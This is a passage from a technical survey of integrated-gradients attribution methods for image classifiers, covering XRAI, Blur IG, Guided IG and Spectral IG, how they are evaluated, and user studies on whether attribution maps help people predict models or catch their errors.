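SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of an image also works with integrated gradients. Completeness then means that the attributions add up to the copies' average score minus the baseline's score. If the original image scores 0.95, the copies average 0.80 and the baseline scores zero, the attributions add up to 0.80. The added noise can also push pixels outside their valid brightness range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats the share of such samples as noise that SmoothGrad itself introduces, and puts it as high as 12.6%.

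### Adding up attributions by region

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, keep the scores from integrated gradients but rank regions instead of pixels. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour, six times over with different settings, and discard segments smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes its own edges.
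3. Compute integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline.
4. Select the segment with the most attribution per unit of area, then repeat until the selected segments cover the image.

To show that attributions to single pixels are unreliable, researchers built random functions of two pixels that peak sharply at one point. Changing either pixel at that point would flip the prediction, yet integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero. The two attributions still had the right sum, so the researchers concluded that attributions to regions are more trustworthy than attributions to single pixels.

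That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The two pixels made up the whole image, and completeness fixes only the total for a whole image, so the attributions of one region among several can still be misleading. The simulation also doesn't show whether the specks on a real photograph are errors of this kind.

XRAI can highlight pixels that the model does not use, because every pixel in a segment shares the segment's rank. It can also miss a feature whose positive and negative attributions cancel, such as a lesion with positive edges and a negative interior. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, say that the segmentation does not depend on the model and that XRAI trades faithfulness for visual coherence. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which used XRAI to explain predictions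 about buttons on phone screens, warns that regions may leave out important details.

### From blurred to sharp

Xu and colleagues proposed Blur IG, which starts from a completely blurred image and adds up gradients as the image sharpens. They argue that blurring shouldn't introduce new features, because it only weakens the light and dark spots already in the image. A baseline of random noise does contain patterns that aren't in the image, and the network may respond to them.

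"Attribution in Scale and Space" reports a test of how natural the images along each path are, using 100 types of object and 50 images of each. For every image, the test recorded the last wrong label the network gave before settling on the right one, and measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for integrated gradients with a random baseline. This is modest evidence that the blurred images are more natural, but it doesn't test the attributions.

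One example offers some evidence about accuracy. For a carton of eggnog, Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top. The network classified containers of similar shape and colour without the printed label as "water jug", which suggests that the label mattered. Covering the label on the same carton would have been a more convincing test.

In a retinal example, integrated gradients highlighted a bright spot that the camera had caused, and Blur IG did not. *Attribution in Scale and Space* counted the highlight as a mistake, which assumes that the network ignored the spot. Yet in 2019 Xu and Sundararajan had counted it as a success when a map highlighted a notch, another suspected trace of the camera. The network might have used the bright spot too, and nobody reported covering it to find out.

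The fully blurred image serves as a baseline for Blur IG, although Xu and colleagues say the method needs none. A pixel in the middle of a wide, even area hardly changes until the blur is very strong, so it tends to get little attribution. They acknowledge that Blur IG favours shape, whereas integrated gradients favours colours that contrast with the baseline.

### Avoiding steep gradients

Guided IG adapts the path to the network. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, typically the lowest 10%, towards their final brightness. It leaves pixels with large gradients until later, because their gradients may have shrunk by then.

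*Guided Integrated Gradients* gives more direct evidence than the earlier papers that the path causes noise. Only the component of the gradient along the path changes the score. On the straight line, the whole gradient was at least about ten times as large as this component. The other components should ideally cancel out over the path, but they often pointed in similar directions from one step to the next, so pixels could build up attribution without affecting the score. This fits the finding by Miglani and colleagues that the saturated part of the line adds noise.

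The paper also tested paths that start from an image, pass through two random points and return to it. Every pixel's attribution averages zero over all such paths, so the paper treated zero as the correct answer. Over 10,000 paths, the mean squared error of Guided IG was roughly a fifth to a quarter of that of integrated gradients on two networks, and slightly more than a quarter on the third. But a method that gave every pixel zero would have had no error, and Guided IG is designed to favor small gradients.

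Guided IG can make a map cleaner but less informative. For F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it moves the features together and attributes 0.5 to each. If we add 0.01x₁ to F, x₂ has the smaller gradient at the baseline, so it moves first. This increases the gradient of x₁, so x₂ keeps moving until it reaches 1, while the output stays at 0. Then x₁ moves and receives all the attribution.

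| Method | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Guided IG | 1.01 | 0 |

The output would still fall to almost nothing without x₂, but x₂ has disappeared from the map. An extra term a thousand times smaller would have the same effect.

An option called *anchors* limits how far the path can stray by forcing it back to the straight line at fixed points. With more anchors, the result becomes more like integrated gradients.

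### Two methods from 2026

The images halfway along Guided IG's path may be unlike any real photograph. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The method applies the Guided IG rule to those numbers, turns each step back into an image and adds up the gradients at those images.

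For 100 ImageNet photographs, the images along this path looked more like the original photograph than those along Guided IG's path, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. However, the explanation now depends on the autoencoder as well as the network it explains. Of the four autoencoders compared, the one with the most accurate reconstructions gave the worst attribution score. Reconstruction is also imperfect, so the path ends with a jump to the real image, and the attribution for that jump relies on a single gradient. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the explained network's score would show whether the jump matters.

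*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, introduces Spectral IG. The method uses *singular value decomposition*, a standard technique, to split the difference between image and baseline into layers, from the strongest pattern to the weakest. The strongest layer is fully added 40% of the way along the path, while a layer one tenth as strong starts only at 54%. In photographs, the strong layers usually hold broad shapes and the weak ones hold texture and noise.

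Spectral IG doesn't satisfy the symmetry axiom of 2017, because pixels that end up equally bright can differ along the way. For example, suppose a four-pixel patch has brightnesses 1 and 0.5 on top and 0.5 and 0.5 below, and the baseline is black. The strongest layer gives 0.95 and 0.59 on top and 0.59 and 0.36 below, so the three pixels that should be 0.5 don't all match until the second layer corrects them. The Spectral IG paper instead proves that if the network gives mirrored images the same score, mirroring the image and baseline mirrors the map.

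Every method in the next table still satisfies implementation invariance, because it depends only on what the network computes, but the methods differ in which of the other axioms they satisfy.

| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | For the average noisy copy | Yes | Yes | On average |
| XRAI | No | No | No | No |
| Blur IG | Yes, against the blurred image | Yes | Yes | No |
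| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spectral IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Losing symmetry may not matter much for images. Xu and colleagues argue that the symmetry axiom makes little sense when position matters, because it ignores where the pixels are.

Kim and colleagues state that Spectral IG's mathematical justification concerns the path and doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. They rely on experiments for evidence of faithfulness, so the case for the method depends on what the scores in those experiments measure.

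### Adding and removing pixels

The *insertion* score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as the tester reveals pixels, starting with those that have the highest attributions. The *deletion* score measures how quickly confidence falls as the tester removes them in the same order. Both are areas under a curve, and a good map has high insertion and low deletion. *DiffID* is insertion minus deletion. These are the DiffID results on ImageNet from the Spectral IG paper:

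| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Newer versions improve on integrated gradients by a large and consistent margin, but the newest don't always score highest. On photographs of pets with ResNet18, Blur IG, from 2020, scored 0.546 and Spectral IG scored 0.521. The manifold-aligned method scored 0.464 in its own paper, whose results table omits Blur IG. That paper and the paper reporting the other two scores both give integrated gradients 0.379, so the figures are probably comparable.

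Like the pixel-removal test of 2016, these scores depend on how the network reacts to unnatural images full of holes. Subtracting one curve from the other removes this problem only if the holes affect both curves equally. They may not, because a connected patch of a photograph looks more natural than the same number of scattered pixels. A tidy map could therefore score better without being more faithful.

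*RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR) addresses the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on the altered ones. When Kim and colleagues used Spectral IG to choose half the pixels to remove from small CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with the other methods. But the retrained network may learn to use different features, so this test measures which pixels hold useful information rather than which ones the original network used. The shape of the removed area can also reveal what the image shows, for example if it is shaped like a bird. Spectral IG also came first on all three networks in a test called ROAD, which is meant to reduce this leak.

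### Measuring information by file size

Kapishnikov and colleagues start from a blurred image, sharpen the areas with the highest attributions first and record how well the network does. They plot its performance against the size of the compressed image file, which is an estimate of how much information the image contains, to produce *performance information curves*. A blurred background is less artificial than a black one, but it can still leave clues such as the colour of the sky.

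They chose file size over the number of revealed pixels because counting pixels penalises methods that highlight connected regions. Their technical reason was that a few pixels along an edge can convey more than the same number in a smooth area. They also cited the 2019 paper on the four properties to argue that people find cluttered maps harder to read, which concerns clarity, not faithfulness.

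Measured by the network's confidence in the original label, XRAI scored 0.720 on Inception, compared with 0.601 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines. On ResNet50, XRAI scored 0.749, slightly below Grad-CAM's 0.760. The researchers considered the measure valid partly because its rankings agreed with what they saw in the maps. If its validity depends on that agreement, the measure can't also be independent evidence that good-looking maps are accurate.

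### Agreement with a person's outline

*Localisation* scores, like the 2016 box test, compare the map with an area that a person has marked. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) explains that these scores measure agreement with an expected explanation. A faithful map of the classifier that relied on snow would therefore score badly.

A common version is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows some of the results in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, all with a black baseline where the method needs one. The ImageNet column covers 3,965 photographs and the retinal column covers 165.

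| Method | ImageNet, Inception-v2 | Retinas, Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| XRAI | 0.765 | 0.793 |

SmoothGrad and unanchored Guided IG improved on integrated gradients for ordinary photographs, but on retinal images they scored below an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. An object in a photograph usually fills one connected area, so spreading attribution smoothly over it raises the score. Signs of retinopathy can be tiny and scattered, and smoothing may erase them. The method that scored best on retinal images stays close to the straight path that integrated gradients follows.

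These figures show that a developer shouldn't choose a method for medical images just because it did well on photographs of dogs, but they can't show which map is most faithful on either kind of image.

### Different maps with the same score

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect a violation of graphical integrity. Suppose an image has four regions, and the network's confidence rises as the tester reveals them in order of attribution:

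| Regions revealed | Confidence | Share of attribution, map A | Share of attribution, map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Map A shows four visible regions, and map B shows one bright region and three that look black. Both rank the regions in the same order, so their insertion and deletion scores are identical.

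*FRInGe* (2026) tests another variant of integrated gradients with *Magnitude Aligned Scoring*, which also considers the size of the attributions. It compares the share of attribution revealed so far with the network's confidence, so map A would do better. This fills a gap in the ranking scores, but the tester still has to use partly blurred images. The confidence curve also depends on the order in which regions are revealed. If the network needs both an eye and a beak to recognise a bird, whichever is revealed second gets the whole rise in confidence.

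### Pixels that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a test in which some attributions are certain to be wrong. They arranged several photographs in a grid and changed the network so that each photograph had its own output. In this setting, called *DiFull*, only one photograph can influence each score, so any attribution for that score that lands on another photograph is wrong. In an ordinary grid test, the whole grid can influence the score, so such attribution might be correct. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a third setting, *DiPart*, as more natural than DiFull but with only partial control over what can influence the score.

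DiFull can detect when a method highlights irrelevant pixels, but it doesn't test whether the attributions within the relevant photograph are right. All the path methods above satisfy the dummy axiom, so they always pass, and the test doesn't help choose between them. XRAI could fail if one of its segments crossed the border between two photographs.

Rao and colleagues also found that integrated gradients performed well in their evaluations after they smoothed its maps. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the network, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the map describes the network more accurately.

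### Which examples to show

Readers often judge a new method from a few maps that the researchers chose to print. *Guided Integrated Gradients* prints one set of examples drawn at random from images where the new method had an above-average localisation score and beat integrated gradients. It also prints a set where integrated gradients won, which is fairer than usual, but neither set shows a typical result.

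Rao and colleagues' remedy, *AggAtt*, ranks all the maps in a test from best to worst by score, divides them into percentile ranges and combines the maps in each range into one picture. The reader can then see how the method does at its best, at its worst and in between. This works well for grids, because the relevant photograph can occupy the same position every time. Combining retinal maps would blur together lesions in different places, so a researcher could instead print individual maps at fixed ranks, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The ranking still depends on the chosen score, so if that score favors tidy maps, the lowest-ranked map may simply be the most cluttered one.

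## Do people understand models and decide better when shown attribution maps?

Attribution maps sometimes help people understand a model, but they have rarely helped people catch its mistakes. In several experiments, people who saw maps got better at noticing which part of an image a model relied on, or at predicting its answers. When doctors have used maps, the maps have added little to the benefit of seeing the model's prediction.

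Automatic tests such as insertion and deletion don't measure whether attribution maps help people, because nobody looks at the map. Experiments with people measure four things: whether viewers like or trust an explanation, whether they read the scores correctly, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they make better decisions. A doctor might like a map, misjudge which lesion has the highest score, correctly predict how the model will grade the next patient, and still accept a wrong grade for the current patient.

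### Reading the scores

Most designers show attributions for text by colouring the words, although Sundararajan and colleagues thought text would avoid the problems of pictures because each word's attribution can be printed beside it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read those colours. They showed 50 paid online participants 150 short reviews each, with every word shaded red, more strongly for higher attribution scores. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The attribution scores were random, so participants could work out the answer only from the colour.

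Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the display as its designers intended. But four other things also affected the ratings:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings drifted upwards as the experiment went on.

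The first effect probably comes from the size of the coloured area. If "terrible" and "bad" have the same score, "terrible" still gets nearly three times as much red. In an image, a larger highlighted area often holds more attribution, because every pixel has its own score. But a word has only one score, so its width should make no difference.

The effect of meaning suggests that participants mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important. Printing the number beside the full stop might not have changed that opinion.

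Participants also rated a word lower if other words in the sentence had higher scores, even when its own colour was the same. A shared colour scale gives equal scores the same colour in every map, but viewers may still judge each colour by those around it.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, and then with 60 people who saw real integrated gradients scores from a model that classifies reviews. Word length was the only factor that distorted how people interpreted the scores in all three experiments. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same effect with SHAP scores and Wikipedia sentences.

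In the third experiment, participants also saw the scores as bar charts, separate from the text. Every bar had the same width and a fixed top and bottom. The bars removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained, including the one caused by comparison with neighbouring words. The researchers also tried adjusting the colours in advance to cancel the expected errors. This removed the upward drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

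The 2019 argument therefore holds only for displays that separate the score from the word. Bars come closer to doing so than colours, but the experiments did not test printed numbers.

It is hard to add up the colours in an image heatmap by eye. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments on visual explanations, with 50 people in each. Some of these used BagNet, a classifier that makes a heatmap for each label and chooses the label whose heatmap values have the largest sum. Participants saw four of these heatmaps for a photograph of a bird and tried to identify the label that BagNet had chosen, which was the one whose map had the most red and the least blue. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet had chosen the right species and 30.0% when it had not. Guessing would have given 25%.

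These heatmaps were faithful by design, and the model's answer depended only on them. But the labels were the model's top candidates, so the sums of their maps may have been close, and the maps looked alike. Printing the sum under each map would have made the task trivial.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

People can prefer an explanation that makes them worse at catching errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in a meal. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Neither explanation is an attribution map, but both can reveal a mistake. For example, if the meal is churros and the photographs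 show sweet potato fries, people can see that the AI has misidentified the food.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The 65 participants in this comparison saw both kinds of explanation. Most of them preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs.

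The explanations helped overall. Participants decided correctly 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with only the AI's answers and 46% with no AI. Still, they would have done just as well by always accepting the AI's answer.

In a separate experiment, 183 people only had to guess what the AI would answer, and 62% of them preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from attention, since people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer but can judge a meal without it. This matters for the 2019 experiments because the eye doctors had to compare two maps side by side, and a doctor busy with patients might pay less attention to the maps and prefer a different one.

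People's trust in a model is an even weaker guide to the quality of an explanation. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake reviews, in which highlighted words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the experimenters had chosen the words at random. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

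People also say they value explanations highly. In the HIVE experiments, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. In high-risk uses, they would therefore accept about 11 more errors in every 100 decisions to get an explanation. That would be reasonable if the explanations helped them catch those errors, but the same experiments suggest that the explanations mostly would not.

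### Predicting the model's answers

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The model was a version of VGG-16 that recognised 20 kinds of object. Participants had to predict whether the model would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, the researchers showed them 12 similar images with the model's classification of each. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples.

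Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs. Showing the model's numerical scores made no significant difference.

All groups overestimated the model. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 6 of the 14 photographs. They correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. A map is least useful for understanding a miss, because it highlights little when the model detects little evidence of a horse. These percentages are rough because there were few photographs of each kind.

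The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the model used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among the others, who mentioned the background and colours more often. So the maps taught people about specific features, but may also have distracted them from other possible causes. Blur, contrast and lighting can all change a model's answer, but a map cannot highlight them because they affect the whole image.

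Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found larger benefits on two of three tasks. They recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 for each task passed their checks. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with new images. Participants saw maps only while studying, so a map couldn't give away the answer.

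- In the first task, the model distinguished wolves from huskies by their background, like the classifier in the LIME experiment. It was wrong on half of the images, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- In the second, it distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to look at details such as veins and edges.
- In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and again half of its answers were wrong.

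The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests. The second row is a control, in which the highlights marked eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the model.

| Map | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
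| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For the wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM helped most. SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image also helped significantly, but the improvement with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. For the leaves, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes.

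These are good results for attribution maps. After seeing only 15 examples, participants who were not experts had learned enough to predict the model's answers to new images. The control makes it unlikely that they did better just because highlights made them look more carefully.

The best method also depended on the size of the visual evidence. Snow fills a large part of a photograph, so Grad-CAM's broad regions suit it, while the veins of a leaf are fine details that a pixel-by-pixel map can show. This fits the localisation results, in which smoother methods did well on ordinary photographs and badly on images of retinas with tiny lesions.

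Colin and colleagues think maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map can highlight the ears of both foxes, and the viewer still won't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. The more similar these parts were, the less the maps helped. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

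The methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. Faithful maps may be hard to use, or the deletion score may be a poor measure of faithfulness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a developer can't use the score to predict which map will help people.

### Catching wrong predictions

A person who works with a model needs to know when to overrule it. In the HIVE experiments, Kim and colleagues tested whether maps help with this, using bird photographs and a model that identified the species. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the maps. In one task, participants saw a single Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was right. In the others, they saw maps for four possible species, then picked the one they thought was correct and the one they thought the model had chosen.

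| Task | Success when the model was right | Success when the model was wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one prediction | 72.4% | 32.8% | 50% |
| Pick the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Pick the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |

When participants judged one prediction at a time, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, participants would have judged only 52.6% of them correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

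The last two rows show why the maps could be informative about the model without exposing its errors. When the model was wrong, participants identified its choice about twice as often as they identified the correct species. They could see which species the model's evidence favored most, but not that the evidence was misleading.

Kim and colleagues describe the acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias. That goes a little beyond the data, because no group judged the predictions without maps. People may tend to assume that a computer is right even without a map. The maps didn't correct this tendency, but the results don't show that they caused it.

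Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included a group without maps in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 people to accept or reject a classifier's labels, 161 of them for ordinary ImageNet photographs and 159 for dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

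One of the heatmaps was a control that did not depend on the classifier. It came from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph. Another came from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best preserves the classifier's score. Only a third of the labels in the test were right, because the researchers included many ordinary errors and many images they had altered to fool the classifier.

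| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dogs. People did best on ImageNet with the similar images, perhaps because they could see that a bird didn't look like other birds with the same label. Different breeds of dog can look almost identical, so the same comparison could mislead people who didn't know the breeds.

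The heatmaps look more useful when we consider how often each kind of image occurs in practice. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the original ImageNet collection. After this reweighting, the classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only its label and confidence decided correctly 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the classifier alone. About half of that improvement came from the heatmaps.

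Part of this benefit could come from people being more willing to accept labels, without getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones without a map, and a map raises both rates by 10 points.

| Share of labels that are right | Correct decisions without the map | Correct decisions with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 82% |
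| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 33% | 67% | 63% |

The map improves decisions when the model is usually right and worsens them when the model is usually wrong. People in the experiment who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, although those who saw the unrelated heatmap tended to accept fewer. This heatmap also improved results on the reweighted photographs, so at least some of the benefit did not come from explaining the classifier. The heatmap may just have drawn attention to the object.

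For dogs, people did worse than the classifier alone even after reweighting, whether or not they saw a heatmap, with a reported fall from 81.1% to 76.5%. Most people can overrule a classifier that calls a teapot a hat, but few know similar dog breeds well enough to overrule it there. So a map is most likely to help a viewer who already knows enough to check the answer. People who saw the three similar images reached 82.9% on dogs, slightly better than the classifier.

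A small test with machine-learning researchers gave a similar ranking on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0% of their decisions right, and the six who used similar images got 76.7% right. The test included very few people and had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM helped.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could predict which maps help people. They used three common scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person drew around the object. The highest correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22, so that score accounted for about 5% of the variation. Most of the correlations were close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between such scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

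Neither experiment tested integrated gradients. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include it, but dropped it after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful to people. They cite an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which integrated gradients maps did not significantly improve people's guesses about the age of a person in a photograph.

### Finding faults in a model

A developer may want to judge the whole model rather than a single prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The researchers had planted faults in some of the models.

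| Model | Median rating with gradient | Median rating with SmoothGrad | Median rating with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but they said they had relied mainly on its predictions. The maps would have been little help, because in a related test, maps for the same training image looked much the same whether the model had been trained with the correct label for that image or the wrong one.

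The model that relied on the background is the more important test because such a model can give correct answers for the wrong reason, and a map may be the only visible sign of the fault. In a separate experiment with birds and dogs, the maps highlighted a planted background. Most participants in the user study noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet their ratings of this model varied widely, and some still recommended it. When the maps came from integrated gradients, the median rating was no lower than for the model without a fault.

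This result is less encouraging than LIME's, where trust in the husky classifier fell sharply among students who saw the explanations. Those students had studied machine learning, and the snow was a single conspicuous clue. The quality testers had to decide for themselves whether an unexpected highlight was a reason to reject the model. Testers might do better if the developer told them what a fault would look like, but the developer would have to know about the fault in advance.

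Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what clue to look for. They trained models to rely on planted clues, then tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation. None was effective at revealing an unknown clue, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map may highlight the background, but the viewer still has to guess that the model relies on the blur rather than the objects there.

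The attribution methods also suggested that a model relied on a misleading clue when it did not, so a developer who trusted the maps could waste time repairing a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown clues. But it proposes a way to score the methods themselves, so a good score would not show whether a person looking at the maps would notice the clue.

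### Making better decisions

Highlighting has helped people more often outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier experiments in which attributions helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews, answer trivia questions and predict dangerously low blood oxygen from tables of medical data. In these tasks, a highlight marks something with a meaning of its own, such as a word or a measurement, so the viewer can judge whether it is good evidence. But even with inputs like these, attributions were of little use for predicting house prices and sometimes made people's predictions worse.

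The measured benefit of a map also depends on what it is compared with. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, highlighting words without showing the model's answer improved people's judgements slightly, and showing the answer improved them much more. If an experiment compared people who had no AI help with people who saw both the answer and a map, most of the improvement would come from the answer.

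The same pattern appears in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with the model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The order should have favoured the map, because the neurosurgeons saw it after two chances to consider each scan. The eye doctors who used integrated gradients likewise got most of their improvement from the model's grades.

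Survey results are more favorable. In one survey described in the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and ease of understanding, but the survey did not test whether the maps improved their decisions. Only eight of the studies in the review, about 16%, had a low risk of bias.

One of those eight compared attribution maps with a different kind of explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see LIME maps, LRP maps or *counterfactual* images, which show how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. People who saw the counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Unlike the maps of the two foxes, these images can show what the model responds to as well as where it is. But the participants were not medical experts, so doctors might respond differently.

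An average over all patients can also hide a benefit. The neurosurgeons' small overall gain could hide a difference between healthy and diseased patients, like the one among the eye doctors, or between scans the model got right and scans it got wrong. A map that helps only when the model is right adds little safety, because in those cases the doctor could simply have accepted the prediction.
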